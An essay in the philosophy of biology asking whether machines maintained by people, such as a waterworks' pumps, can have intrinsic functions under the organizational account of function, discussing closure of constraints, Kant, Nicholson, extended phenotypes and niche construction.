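# Human-maintained machines and the organizational closure of socio-technical systems

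## Functions, self-maintenance and closure

The organizational account of function, a theory in the philosophy of biology, holds that a part has a function when it helps maintain a self-maintaining system that in turn produces and maintains the part. Organs fit this description well, but machines seem not to, because people build and repair them from outside. Several of the theory's defenders conclude that a machine has no function of its own, only the one its makers and users give it.

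That conclusion depends on what counts as part of the system. A pump in a city's waterworks does not repair itself, but the waterworks also includes fitters who repair the pump, an office that pays them out of water bills, and perhaps a college that trains their replacements. Researchers call such a combination of machines, people and rules a socio-technical system. If the combination maintains itself as an organism does, its pumps may have functions in the same sense as hearts. Deciding whether it does, and what is missing if it doesn't, requires a fairly exact idea of how an organism maintains itself.

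### The heart and the pump

A heart and a water pump both push fluid through tubes, and both can do it well or badly. But the pump's function is extrinsic, meaning that the pump has it because it serves the ends of someone outside it. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, repeats the philosopher Daniel Nicholson's point that a user or designer assigns a function to a hammer, a thermostat or an engine. Nobody designed the heart, and its pumping matters first of all to the body it belongs to. Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, calls such goals intrinsic, because what a living system does has some importance for the system itself. A part's intrinsic function depends only on the organization of the system it belongs to, whatever any designer, user or observer may want.

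Function is difficult to explain in terms a scientist could accept because a claim about function does two things that an ordinary causal claim does not. "The function of the heart is to pump blood" partly explains why there are hearts. It also sets a standard by which a heart that cannot pump is failing, but one that beats inaudibly is not. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) call these the teleological and normative dimensions of function, and judge the two established theories by how well each accounts for them.

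On the causal-role theory, proposed by the philosopher Robert Cummins in 1975, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. The heart's function is to circulate blood because that is its contribution to circulation, and why hearts exist is a separate question. Mossio and colleagues object that the theory counts too many things as functions. Nearly any system has capacities, and nearly any part contributes to one of them, so the theory gives no principled way to distinguish a function from a malfunction or a lucky accident. A tumour, for example, contributes to a body's capacity to waste away. Some philosophers have narrowed the theory by counting only contributions to a system's goals, defined as states to which the system returns after a disturbance, but on that definition purely physical systems that settle into equilibrium also have goals. Defenders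 of the causal-role theory mostly reject the demand for a principled distinction. Carl Craver, for example, holds that background assumptions outside the theory settle which capacity is relevant. Mossio and colleagues find this at odds with how both scientists and ordinary speakers use the word "function".

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effects theory, which defines a part's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier parts of the same type. Hearts exist because ancestral hearts pumped, so the theory explains both why hearts are there and why a heart that does not pump is defective. Organizational theorists charge the theory with epiphenomenalism, because ascribing a function under it gives information only about the part's lineage, not about what the part now does for the animal. Bich adds that biologists commonly identify a function by studying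 a present organism and reconstruct its evolutionary past only afterwards. This argument is weaker than it looks, since a selected-effects theorist can treat present usefulness as evidence of past selection. The epiphenomenalism charge is more serious. Millikan and Neander reply that present usefulness cannot by itself distinguish a part's proper function from a chance benefit, so a theory of function must not depend on it.

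### Three conditions for a function

Mossio and colleagues try to derive both the explanation and the standard from a system's current organization. They start with a candle flame, a much simpler system than an organism. Combustion produces the flame, and the flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion to continue, vaporizes more wax, and sets up a convection current that draws in oxygen and carries off waste gases. The flame therefore helps maintain the conditions for its own existence. Part of the reason combustion is happening at the top of the wick is that its effects keep it going. The process also has to produce these effects, in a thin sense of "has to", because otherwise it stops.

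Nobody thinks the parts of a flame have functions, though, and Mossio and colleagues explain this by the flame's lack of organizational differentiation. A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to a single large-scale pattern that sustains the whole, so we cannot assign different contributions to different parts. A living cell, by contrast, makes separate structures that help sustain it in different ways. Its membrane keeps substances at workable concentrations, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins. Differentiation requires a system to generate its own distinct parts, not just to contain a variety of ingredients.

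A part has a function, on the resulting definition, if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Contribution: the part helps to maintain the organization of the system.
2. Production: the part comes into being and persists under constraints that this organization exerts.
3. Differentiation: the system produces distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets the conditions of contribution, production and differentiation. It helps to maintain the body by pumping blood, which carries nutrients to the cells, removes their waste and steadies the body's temperature and acidity. The body grows the heart and keeps it alive, and also makes many other organs that do other things. Combustion in a candle meets contribution and production, at least as Mossio and colleagues described it in 2009, but not differentiation.

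Under these conditions, oxygen has no function in an animal, because the animal does not produce it, even though it cannot live without it. A diseased heart that no longer pumps properly still owes its existence to a differentiated body but has stopped contributing to the body's maintenance, which Mossio and colleagues call a dysfunction. Reproductive organs are harder to explain, since they do little to maintain the animal that has them. Defenders of the account respond by considering self-maintenance across generations.

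A part can have a function without being indispensable. Sight, unlike a heartbeat, is not necessary for life, because blind people can find their way and their food differently. Mossio and colleagues say that a blind person has moved to another "regime of self-maintenance", meaning one of several specific organizations possible for a system of that class. They also use this notion to allow a part more than one function. The nose warms and moistens air, and in a more complex regime it also holds up spectacles. The sound of the heart does nothing for the body in the wild, but where there are doctors it permits a diagnosis that may save the heart. Mossio and colleagues describe this wider regime as one that includes socio-technical interactions. The founding statement of the theory therefore already allows an organ to acquire a function from an arrangement involving physicians and opticians.

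### Constraints and time scales

The production condition depends on the term "constraint", which the 2009 paper used rather loosely. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, defined a constraint as a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged on the time scale of that process. Bich's example is a pipe that carries water from a pond across hills and a valley to a tank. The pipe directs water that would otherwise spread out in all directions, and the pipe is unchanged afterwards.

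More formally, take a process in which A becomes B, and a time scale τ that is characteristic of it. A structure C is a constraint on that process at τ if and only if:

- the process with C differs, as far as B is concerned, from the process without C, at τ; and
- those aspects of C that make the difference stay the same throughout the process, at τ.

Something is a constraint only for a given process at a given time scale. Blood vessels are a constraint on the transport of oxygen. Without them oxygen would diffuse; the vessels bring it close to every cell, and their layout does not change in the time a molecule takes to travel from the lungs. Over months the layout does change, as new vessels grow. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, is a constraint on that reaction. It binds briefly to the reacting substances but has returned to its original form by the time the reaction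 is complete. Over longer periods it decays.

Montévil and Mossio distinguish the heart's architecture, which is a constraint, from its energy stores, which are not. This explains how the heart can act as a constraint even though it appears to transfer energy to the blood, when a constraint should lose nothing to the process it acts on. The energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, and each beat depletes them, so the stores belong to the process. The architecture consists of the fibres, the chambers and the pathways that conduct the electrical signal. It stays the same from beat to beat and channels the release of chemical energy into the movement of blood. The casing and impeller of a water pump could be described in the same way. Being a constraint is therefore not enough to have a function, and the difference between the heart and the pump must lie in how their constraints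 come to exist.

### The definition of closure

Constraints such as pipes and enzymes wear out, and something has to repair or replace them. Montévil and Mossio say that one constraint depends on another when the second acts, at its own time scale, on a process that produces the features that let the first act as a constraint. An enzyme depends in this sense on ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, and on messenger RNA, the copied instructions that ribosomes read. Both shape the enzyme's production without being used up by it. The dependence is direct when no later step intervenes in producing the relevant feature. Messenger RNA directly affects how many copies of a protein the cell makes, but it affects the protein's final shape only indirectly, because other proteins finish the folding.

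With these terms in hand the definition of closure is short. A set of constraints realizes closure if, for each constraint in the set,

1. it depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set; and
2. at least one other constraint in the set depends on it.

For what they call strict closure, Montévil and Mossio also require that the set cannot be split into two sets that are each closed. Without this condition, two animals that have nothing to do with each other would count as one closed system.

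Five constraints, C1 to C5, illustrate the definition. C2 depends on C3, C3 on C4, and C4 on C2, which makes a loop. C1 depends on the loop but contributes nothing to it. C5 helps to sustain the loop but isn't produced by anything in it. Only C2, C3 and C4 are closed, and they make up the system. C1 and C5 belong to its surroundings, however important they are.

The loop has a consequence for time. Let C2, C3 and C4 do their work at the time scales τ2, τ3 and τ4. Because C4 depends on C2, the production of C4 runs at τ2; likewise the production of C3 runs at τ4 and that of C2 at τ3. For each constraint, subtract the scale of its production from the scale of its work, and add up the results:

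(τ4 − τ2) + (τ3 − τ4) + (τ2 − τ3) = 0

Unless all three scales are equal, at least one of these differences is positive and at least one is negative, so some constraints in the loop must act faster than they are produced, and others slower. Organisms have both kinds. An enzyme acts in far less time than the cell takes to build it, whereas alkaline phosphatase, a protein that cells make fairly quickly, governs the slow hardening of bone. Closure therefore can't be observed at a single moment. Montévil and Mossio estimate that, for an adult mammal, one has to consider processes lasting from a fraction of a second to a substantial part of the animal's life.

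On this version of the theory, functions are the constraints that belong to a closed set. A constraint performs a function when it channels a process within an organization that maintains that constraint.

### Why a closed system still has to eat

"Closed" can be misleading here, because a closed system in physics exchanges no matter with its surroundings, whereas a closed set of constraints cannot exist in isolation. Its members decay, and rebuilding them takes work, which requires energy from outside. The biologist Stuart Kauffman called this arrangement a work–constraint cycle. Energy does useful work only when something channels its release, as a cylinder and piston channel the expansion of a hot gas. In an idealized heat engine the cylinder and piston are given, but a cell uses part of the work to make the structures that channel the energy. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) still identifies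 this as the step from a flame to a cell.

So matter and energy pass through the system, while the constraints that direct them depend on one another. An animal consumes food, which is an input, and rebuilds the gut that digests it, which is a constraint. A system with closure can also rely on outside constraints such as C5, and Montévil and Mossio insist that closure always holds relative to some set of external conditions.

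The same distinction rules out many natural cycles. Sea water becomes cloud, rain, river and then sea again, but each stage turns into the next without channeling the production of any other. The ground and the sun do shape the cycle, but the cycle does not produce them. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) calls this kind of cycle a closure of processes and places candles and tornadoes in the same class, but cautions that such systems do not necessarily realize a closure of constraints.

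This changes the reason for excluding the flame. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues held that a flame is closed but undifferentiated. Under the later, stricter definition, systems of this kind do not achieve closure. Bich writes that hurricanes and whirlwinds do not produce their own components and exist largely because of external conditions. The flame has no functions under either definition. Requiring differentiation adds less under the later one, because a constraint that must depend on *another* constraint already implies at least two parts with different roles. Bich still keeps it as a separate condition.

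### From autopoiesis to closure, and beyond

Kant had already distinguished living things from watches by noting that the parts of a living thing produce one another, but the modern theory descends more directly from two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In the early 1970s they coined the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary. Varela later described this circular arrangement as organizational closure, a term he developed fully in a 1979 book, according to *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026). Montévil and Mossio kept the idea but objected that it did not specify which constituents close on one another or how the circle relates to the flow of energy, so they proposed closure of constraints to address both problems.

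Bich thinks that answer is also incomplete. Closure, as Montévil and Mossio define it, covers how parts are made and repaired but hardly addresses when they should act. Bacteria, for example, need the amino acid tryptophan and can make it, but doing so is wasteful when their surroundings supply it. When tryptophan is plentiful, two molecules of it attach to a repressor protein, which then binds to the DNA and blocks production of the enzymes that make more. When tryptophan runs short, the protein detaches from the DNA and production resumes. Bich calls such a part a regulatory constraint. The cell makes it like any other part, but it acts on other constraints in response to conditions. Bich thinks no organism could maintain its closure without such regulation, so a convincing case of self-maintenance should show control as well as repair.

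These definitions do not refer to cells or biology. Montévil and Mossio note that every organism realizes closure but that a system that realizes closure need not be an organism. Bich allows that parts of ecosystems and symbiotic partnerships could have functions if those systems were shown to be closed. Critics object to this breadth, arguing that the theory attributes functions to things that plainly have none (the liberality objection). In 2009, Mossio and colleagues expected their account to eventually cover artifacts as well as organs, but left the detailed examination for later.

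## The case that machines have no functions of their own

The view that a machine has no function of its own is much older than the organizational account. Immanuel Kant argued for a version of it in 1790, using a watch as his example. Daniel Nicholson has given the view its fullest modern defense. He accepts the organizational account and uses it to explain how organisms and machines differ.

### Kant's watch

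Every part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, and the parts move one another. But *Kant's Critique of Judgement* points out that no wheel produces another wheel, and no watch produces other watches. A watch does not replace its missing parts or repair itself when it goes wrong. The cause of its parts lies outside it, in a watchmaker who worked from an idea of the whole.

Kant's contrasting example is a tree. A tree produces other trees, and it also produces itself, since it grows by converting the matter it absorbs into material of its own kind. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree makes its leaves, but it dies if they are repeatedly stripped off. In Kant's terms, a machine has only "moving power", while an organism has a "formative power" that it passes on to its materials.

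The two examples illustrate Kant's two requirements for what he calls a natural purpose. Its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets the first requirement, because nobody would make a balance wheel except as part of a watch, but it fails the second because its parts do not produce one another.

*Teleology and the Organism* (Gambarotto and Nahas 2022) explains that Kant thought natural science could admit only mechanical causes, and that the only other kind of cause he recognized was a rational agent's intention. He therefore treated purposiveness as a rule that guides research into organisms, and denied that it explains them. He did not conclude that trees really have purposes. Organizational theorists keep his contrast but drop this restriction. They treat mutual production as an ordinary causal fact about some systems,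 so one can look for it in a waterworks as well as in a tree.

### Nicholson's two kinds of purposiveness

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues against the idea, which he traces to Descartes, that an organism is a kind of machine. He grants that both turn energy into work and have different parts that operate together towards some end. But he calls an organism intrinsically purposive, since it acts to maintain itself, and a machine extrinsically purposive. He bases this difference on how each system comes to exist and keeps going. People make and assemble a machine's parts, and an outside agent has to notice when a part is defective and replace it, while an organism makes and assembles its own parts and detects and replaces the defective ones itself.

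One objection is that many machines regulate themselves. A thermostat holds a room at a set temperature, and some torpedoes steer towards their targets. In 1950 Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics (the study of control by feedback), argued that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living one, we must, for consistency, credit both with the same kind of purpose. Nicholson replies that behaviour is only evidence of purpose, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the eighteenth century the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that swallowed grain and later appeared to excrete it, and the duck influenced physiologists' debates about digestion. An inspection after Vaucanson's death found that the grain never reached the tail, which had been loaded with fake excrement before each show.

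Nicholson also replies that a thermostat continues to exist when someone switches it off, while an organism cannot stop its activity without losing its structure. This is slightly too strong, since frozen embryos survive with their metabolism halted. Still, an organism's activity normally keeps it in existence, unlike a thermostat's.

Nicholson also claims that whole machines have functions but whole organisms do not. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. The pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which helps the air conditioner work well, which benefits its owner. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits the elephant, but the elephant itself isn't for anything. Likewise, an air conditioner malfunctions when it does not do what we want, whereas an elephant has to meet the standards set by its own survival.

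McLaughlin (2009), in *Artifacts and Organisms*, goes further and doubts that we need the word "function" for artifacts at all. A hammer's function derives from the purpose people have in making it or picking it up, so we could say "purpose" instead without losing anything. He admits a slight difficulty with the parts of complex artifacts, where we may want to distinguish what a part does in the system from what somebody merely thinks it does. A pump in a waterworks is one such part.

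### The argument step by step

Nicholson gives his argument in prose. As a list of premises it runs roughly like this:

1. **Function.** A part has an intrinsic function only if it helps maintain a system that produces and maintains the part, and only if its work is ultimately good for that system.
2. **Production.** People design and build the machine and its parts.
3. **Maintenance.** People decide when the parts need repair or replacement, and do the work.
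4. **Benefit.** The machine's operation serves people's ends.
5. **Boundary.** The system in question is the single machine, so these people are outside it.
6. **Conclusion.** Neither the machine nor any of its parts has an intrinsic function. Whatever functions they have are extrinsic.

Only the boundary premise requires a waterworks' designers, fitters and customers to be outside it. The premises about production, maintenance and benefit would be just as true if the waterworks included them.

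The phrase "from outside" also covers three relations. Someone outside a thing may produce it, maintain it or benefit from it. In some cases only one or two of these relations hold, but all three hold for an air conditioner, which makes them easy to treat as one.

Having an outside maker does not rule out having ends of one's own. If biologists built a living cell from scratch, it would be artificial, but it would maintain itself from then on, and Nicholson would count it as intrinsically purposive. (He does not think they had done so by 2013. The J. Craig Venter Institute's announcement of 2010 concerned a synthetic copy of a natural genome, which its researchers had put into an existing cell.) Nor does a thing need a maker to have an extrinsic function. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis that defends the contrast between organisms and artifacts, gives the example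 of a rock that someone uses to hammer in a stake. Nobody made the rock, and it has a function only while it is in use. Origin therefore does little to determine whether a thing's functions are its own. The relevant point in Kant's remarks about production is that the watch makes no *replacement* parts, which concerns maintenance.

Benefit to an outside user is not decisive either. Nicholson accepts in a footnote that using domesticated animals for human ends gives them a function they would not have in nature, and describes their activity as "hijacked" by their users. A dairy cow therefore has a function for the farmer, as an air conditioner has one for its owner, yet the cow's heart still has the function of keeping the cow alive. The parts of a whole can have intrinsic functions even when the whole serves someone else, and the claim that whole organisms have no functions holds only for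 organisms that nobody is using.

Kant had already distinguished usefulness from inner organization. Reindeer are useful to the Laplander and sandy soil is good for pine trees, but in his view this does not establish that reindeer or sand exist for those purposes. He discusses these examples separately from the watch. A watch running in a forgotten drawer benefits nobody, but that does not give it an end of its own either.

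Outside maintenance is a much more serious problem for machines. Their parts wear out, and nothing inside an ordinary machine repairs them. But a heart cannot build or repair itself in isolation either, and the rest of the body does this for it. Nicholson himself says that the parts of an organism, considered apart from the whole, are extrinsically purposive and depend for their production and repair on an "external agent", namely the organism. He thinks this is why biologists learn so much by studying organs as if they were machines. The heart nevertheless has an intrinsic function, because the heart and what maintains it belong to the same system. Maintenance therefore counts against an intrinsic function only if it comes from outside the whole system, rather than just from outside the part.

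### What depends on the boundary

The conclusion therefore depends on taking the single machine as the system. The fitter who repairs a pump is then an outside agent, and the pump has no intrinsic function. But if the system is the whole waterworks, the fitter may be related to the pump roughly as the body is to the heart, and the other premises no longer settle whether the pump has an intrinsic function. Theorists who find closure in ecosystems and farms widen the system in much this way.

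Nicholson draws the boundary around the whole machine and the whole organism because he wants to refute the idea that organisms are machines. But the large differences between an air conditioner and an elephant don't show that a pump is unlike a heart. If anything, his claim that whole machines have functions makes them similar to organs, which also have functions.

Nicholson's footnote on insect colonies and biofilms (layers of microbes living together) makes it difficult for him to justify the boundary by saying that a machine is a distinct object with clear edges. A worker bee seems to serve its colony as much as itself, which is awkward for the claim that organisms are intrinsically purposive. Nicholson answers that these are also the cases where it is hard to tell a population from a single superorganism. He takes this match as a good reason to use intrinsic purposiveness to decide what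 counts as an organism. But then we have to find the boundary by tracing what maintains what, rather than fix it beforehand by looking at edges. To be consistent, we would have to find out whether the pumps, fitters and billing office maintain one another before calling the fitters outsiders.

The benefit condition does not restore the boundary either. In *Having a Good*, McLaughlin (2000) holds that to have a good, meaning to be able to benefit, is to be a self-reproducing system, one that continually rebuilds itself. He applies this to societies as well as animals. If the Hopi rain dance has the function of increasing social cohesion, then Hopi society has a good. A waterworks that continually rebuilt itself would also have a good by this definition, though its customers benefit too, and whose ends it serves is a separate dispute.

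Even without the boundary premise, the argument shows that no ordinary machine, with or without feedback control, has intrinsic functions by virtue of its internal organization alone. If a pump has an intrinsic function, it has it as part of a larger system, and anyone who claims this must show that the larger system does for the pump what a body does for a heart.

That is a demanding requirement, because a body makes its heart as well as repairing it. Nicholson stresses how far an organism shapes its own parts. In the 1940s, the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser produced newt embryos with different numbers of chromosome sets. Embryos with more sets had fewer, larger cells. In a cross-section of one kidney duct, embryos with five sets had one to three cells around the wall, normal embryos three to five, and those with a single set five to eight. The duct stayed the same size and thickness. Machine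 parts, by contrast, exist before the machine does and keep their properties outside it. A waterworks might buy its pumps from a manufacturer that sells the same model to breweries. If the waterworks has to produce its pumps as a body produces a heart, we may have to include the manufacturer in the system, then perhaps the manufacturer's suppliers, and it is hard to say where this would stop.

Another of Nicholson's contrasts looks weaker if the system includes the people who maintain the machine. An organism constantly replaces its materials while remaining the same organism, but he writes that a machine always consists of the same material components unless "an external agent interferes". Repair is interference of this kind. But a waterworks that includes its fitters also replaces its pipes and pumps over the decades and remains the same waterworks.

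### Recent versions of the contrast

Recent writers in the Kantian and organizational tradition still distinguish organisms from machines, though some draw the boundary more firmly than others. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, an artifact is extrinsically purposive because its parts depend on an idea of the whole in its maker's mind. An organism needs no such idea, because its parts produce the whole by acting on one another. The paper treats closure of constraints as the modern form of this view. However, a footnote allows that nests and hives might belong to a larger self-determining organization, such as a bird together with its nest, to the extent that the animals make these structures and the structures help maintain the animals. In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, Fourie (2025) extends the older contrast to AI systems. He considers their ends extrinsic, like a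 bed's, because people impose them through design, training and deployment.

*A Matter of Time* makes a more limited claim. Repair and goals remain mostly "externally anchored" in conventional machines, but this is a fact about how people currently build them. The paper allows that a nonliving system with its own closure could count as an agent if it also had norms of viability and could anticipate. It also discusses viruses. A virus in isolation is not autonomous, because it cannot regenerate the constraints it needs, but together with a host it can take part in agent-like processes. The paper does not extend this to machines and their human maintainers, but the example shows that the verdict on a thing can change when it is considered together with what sustains it.

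Nahas would resist the wider boundary most firmly. In the thesis, a thing has a function when it contributes to an agent's goal, so artifacts can have functions only if there are organisms with goals. If a waterworks maintained itself perfectly but was not an agent, its pumps would have no functions beyond those they have for people. This argument uses a different definition of function from the organizational account's, so it does not show that the pump fails that account's own test.

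Nahas also considers applying the organizational account directly to artifacts. A knife does not keep itself in existence by cutting, and a blunt knife still exists. Perhaps a society keeps knives in existence as a *type* because they are useful, in which case the society would be the self-maintaining system. Nahas worries that this uses "existence" too loosely, because the word can refer to one knife or to knives in general. The worry is reasonable, but it applies less to the pump in a waterworks, since the fitters maintain that particular pump because it pumps.

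## Artifacts as extensions of human organisms

One way to include a machine in the system is to treat it as part of the people who make and use it. In the 1860s the novelist Samuel Butler described machines as extra limbs, and biologists have since proposed something related about the things animals build. If a web belongs to a spider's biology as its legs do, perhaps spectacles and pumps belong to human biology. Their functions would then derive from human life, and because a human body already maintains itself, nobody would have to show that a whole waterworks maintains itself too.

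### Genes for dams and webs

The biologist Richard Dawkins developed the proposal in his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*. Biologists usually take a gene's phenotypic effects to be its effects on the body that carries it. Dawkins's chapter *The long reach of the gene* extends the term to all of a gene's effects on the world, with caddis flies as an example. A caddis larva lives on a river bed and cements bits of material into a tube-shaped house, which it carries around like a snail's shell. Larvae with genes for building effective houses survived more often, so those genes spread. The genes presumably work through the larva's nervous system and behaviour, but geneticists would see their effect in the houses and could speak of genes for house shape just as they speak of genes for leg shape.

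A beaver dam makes a pond that protects the beavers' lodge and gives them a safe route to food, so genes that lead to better dams tend to spread. Genes that improve a spider's web increase its catch, so they tend to spread too. On the selected-effects theory, dams and webs therefore have functions for the same reason hearts do.

Dawkins counts an artifact as part of an animal's extended phenotype only if differences in the artifact result from differences in genes and affect how well those same genes survive. A beaver's footprints may vary with its genes for foot shape, but they don't affect how well those genes survive. Dawkins argued in a 2004 reply to critics that human buildings don't qualify either. We have no reason to think that buildings differ because their architects carry different alleles (variants of a gene), or that a successful building spreads its architect's alleles.

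Dawkins's sketch *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, which imagines a research centre opening in 2032, allows for genes from several organisms to shape one artifact, so the number of builders isn't the problem. The institute's geneticists study silkworm cocoons and spider webs. But tool use by chimpanzees and sea otters comes under "memetics", the study of units of culture, so Dawkins seems to treat even some animal artifacts differently from webs.

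Some evolutionary psychologists define extended phenotypes more broadly, including cosmetics and religious rituals because they come from minds that many people's genes helped to build. That genetic influence may explain why people build shelters at all, but not why one city has steam pumps and another has electric ones. Dawkins's condition concerns differences of that kind.

### Dairying and inherited environments

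In their 2003 book *Niche Construction*, John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman define niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. In addition to genes, offspring then inherit a modified environment, which the three call ecological inheritance.

Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, compare niche construction with the extended phenotype. Dawkins considers how a beaver dam affects selection on the genes for dam building, but the dam also changes selection on the beavers' other traits, from their social behaviour to their vulnerability to disease. These effects last as long as the dam, lake and lodge, which often outlive the beavers that built them. Niche construction also needs no strong genetic basis, so activities that people learn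 can count.

For many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that building them altered the builders' evolution. Dairying is the best-researched case of a human activity that altered human evolution. Almost all babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but many adults cannot, because their bodies stop making enough of the enzyme lactase. Adults who continue to make it are more common in populations with a history of dairy farming. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations for this, one from the standpoint of Laland, who defends niche construction theory, and one from that of his four sceptical co-authors.

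The two accounts agree on the main steps. People learned to keep animals for milk, and their children grew up with the herds and the milk. In those surroundings, alleles for digesting milk in adulthood became an advantage and spread. Later research established that dairying preceded the genetic change, although biologists had long favoured the opposite order. Why the alleles were so useful is less settled. In 2022 Richard Evershed and colleagues argued, from pottery residues and ancient DNA, that famine and disease explain the alleles' spread better than the amount of milk people used.

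Sceptics argue that the evolutionary effects of dairying require no new theory. In their view, dairying changed the environment and natural selection then acted on the population, as it would after a change of climate. Laland replies that the milk supply, unlike the climate, depends in every generation on what the population has learned, so the environment and the genes change together. He therefore counts niche construction as an evolutionary process in its own right, comparable in importance to natural selection.

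Dawkins denies this. *Multiple routes to adaptation*, which defends niche construction, says supporters of the idea have to overcome the argument that selection has already produced the beaver's building behaviour and therefore also explains the dam's later effects. In his 2004 reply, Dawkins also complained that the term "niche construction" confuses building that benefits the builder's genes with any change an animal happens to make to its surroundings, and he wanted the phrase "abandoned forthwith".

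The argument from earlier selection is much stronger for beaver dams than for dairy farming, for which there are no genes. The human ability to learn, which Dawkins could attribute to selection, is equally compatible with not farming dairy at all.

His complaint about breadth matters more for functions. The 2003 definition counts the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal as niche construction, along with the chemical changes its corpse makes in the soil. Those changes surely have no function for the dead animal. Laland can include human housing, which Dawkins excludes, as something that improves the fit between people and their surroundings without being an adaptation in the strict sense. But we still need another test to decide which of the things people make have functions.

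### A web, a dam, a pair of glasses and a pacemaker

The organizational account offers such a test, because it is based on what a thing does now, whatever its genetic history. Its conditions of contribution and production don't require a structure to be inside the body, so one outside it might meet them. Saborido and Heras-Escribano (2023) argue in *Affordances and organizational functions* that an organism's closure extends into its surroundings. One of their examples is a rabbit's burrow. Rabbits dig it, hide in it from predators and leave it to their young, while their droppings enrich the soil.

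The two philosophers anticipate the objection that organisms do not produce most of what they rely on. They reply with the idea of an affordance, a psychologist's term for a possibility of action that the surroundings offer an animal. Nothing is edible except in relation to an animal that can eat it, so in their view the organism and its environment together produce the property of being edible. This argument applies too widely, because oxygen is breathable only in relation to animals that breathe it and so would have a function after all. A bird's digestion may explain why a berry counts as food, but a bush made the berry. It seems better to ask who makes and repairs the thing itself.

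| Artifact | Does the organism make and maintain it? | Does the organism's survival depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spider's web | Yes, from its own silk | Yes, if it catches its food this way |
| Beaver's dam | Yes, but often with relatives, and other beavers may have built it | In some places |
| Glasses | No, apart from cleaning them and buying new ones | Rarely |
| Pacemaker | No | Yes, for some patients |

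Of the things animals build, the spider's web comes closest to being an organ. Many spiders renew their webs daily, and the prey caught in one web nourishes the glands that make silk for the next. This is the kind of loop that Montévil and Mossio look for in biological organization. The web also meets the requirement of differentiation, because the spider's other parts, such as its legs and fangs, do different jobs.

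A dam is less straightforward. On deep rivers and lakes many beavers live in burrows in the bank and build no dam. This doesn't deprive other beavers' dams of a function, because a part can contribute to one regime of self-maintenance and be absent from another. Inheritance is more awkward. A beaver that takes over its parents' dam keeps it in existence but did not bring it into existence, so the dam fully meets the production condition only if we take the family or lineage as the system. (The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has raised a related question about devices that human parents hand down to their children.)

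Glasses help a person much as good eyesight does. The wearer's eyes affect the shape of the lenses through the prescription, but someone else grinds the lenses. Seeing well may help the wearer earn the money for the next pair, which completes a loop, but that loop runs through an employer, an optician and a factory.

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses that keep the heart from beating too slowly, and some patients would die quickly if it stopped. But the body neither makes nor repairs it, and a surgeon has to replace the unit when the battery runs down after some years. In Montévil and Mossio's five-constraint example, the pacemaker would be C5, which helps to sustain the loop although nothing in the loop produces it. Its position inside the chest doesn't change this, just as the web's position outside the body doesn't disqualify the web.

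The view that artifacts are extensions of organisms works well for a spider's web but badly for the human devices it was meant to explain. Even with a pacemaker, which is about as closely integrated with the body as a machine can be, the patient's body does none of the maintenance.

### From the individual to the collective

A spider's web counts as an extension of the spider because the spider both maintains it and depends on it. Large human artifacts rarely have this relationship with any one person. A fitter may repair a city's pumps all week but live in a village with its own well. If the fitter resigns, the waterworks hires someone else and the fitter finds another job. A baby in the city depends on the pumps but does nothing to keep them running. It is therefore hard to call the pumps an extension of either the fitter or the baby.

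A natural reply is to treat the collective as the unit. A city's inhabitants and workers together maintain the pumps and could not carry on for long without them. The example of the inherited dam suggested something similar, since the beaver family fitted the production condition better than any single beaver did.

In *The bootstrapped artefact*, Schyfter (2009) explains in detail how a collective could give an artifact its function. He is responding to philosophers who analyse an artifact as a physical structure plus a function that depends on human intentions. He thinks they take the function too much for granted. His example is a waiter's corkscrew. The shaped metal exists whatever anyone thinks, as a cat would go on living if everyone decided to call it a monkey. But it is a corkscrew only among people with corked bottles and customary ways of opening them, much as a person is a group's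 leader only while the group treats that person as one. People who had never seen a wine bottle might use the corkscrew as a drill.

For Schyfter, a corkscrew's function is entirely like leadership. Collective use creates it, and the metal only limits what uses are possible. The practice also keeps itself going. Experienced waiters teach new ones, who learn from how others have opened bottles and in turn set an example, and colleagues and customers object when someone does it wrong. The practice also sets a standard for corkscrews. One that shredded the cork might still let the wine out, but we would call it a bad corkscrew because we don't like drinking bits of cork.

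This resembles closure, but the loop only maintains a practice. Teaching waiters to open bottles does not produce corkscrews, and the waiters do not need corkscrews to survive. An artifact also does not have to do what people use it for. Artiga (2016), in *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions*, discusses amulets that people make as protection against the evil eye, though no amulet has ever provided it. If enough people use them this way, protection seems to be their function on Schyfter's account. An organizational theorist would have to find something that the amulets actually help to maintain.

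New inventions are also a problem for Schyfter's account. As Artiga points out, the first telephone already had the function of transmitting sound, although it was not a copy of an earlier telephone. Schyfter holds that a function becomes proper when enough people recognize it, so he would have to say either that the first telephone had no proper function or that its inventor's circle included enough people to give it one. The organizational account avoids this problem because it does not require a tradition of use.

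Schyfter explains why a pump's function need not depend on what any particular engineer or fitter has in mind. But that function is still extrinsic, even when the users are a whole society. For it to be intrinsic, the city and its pumps would have to maintain each other, as they may well do. Each inhabitant is a self-maintaining organism, but that would no longer be enough, because none of them is related to the pump as a spider is to its web. The city would have to maintain itself as a whole, and we hoped to avoid having to prove that by treating the pump as an extension of human bodies.

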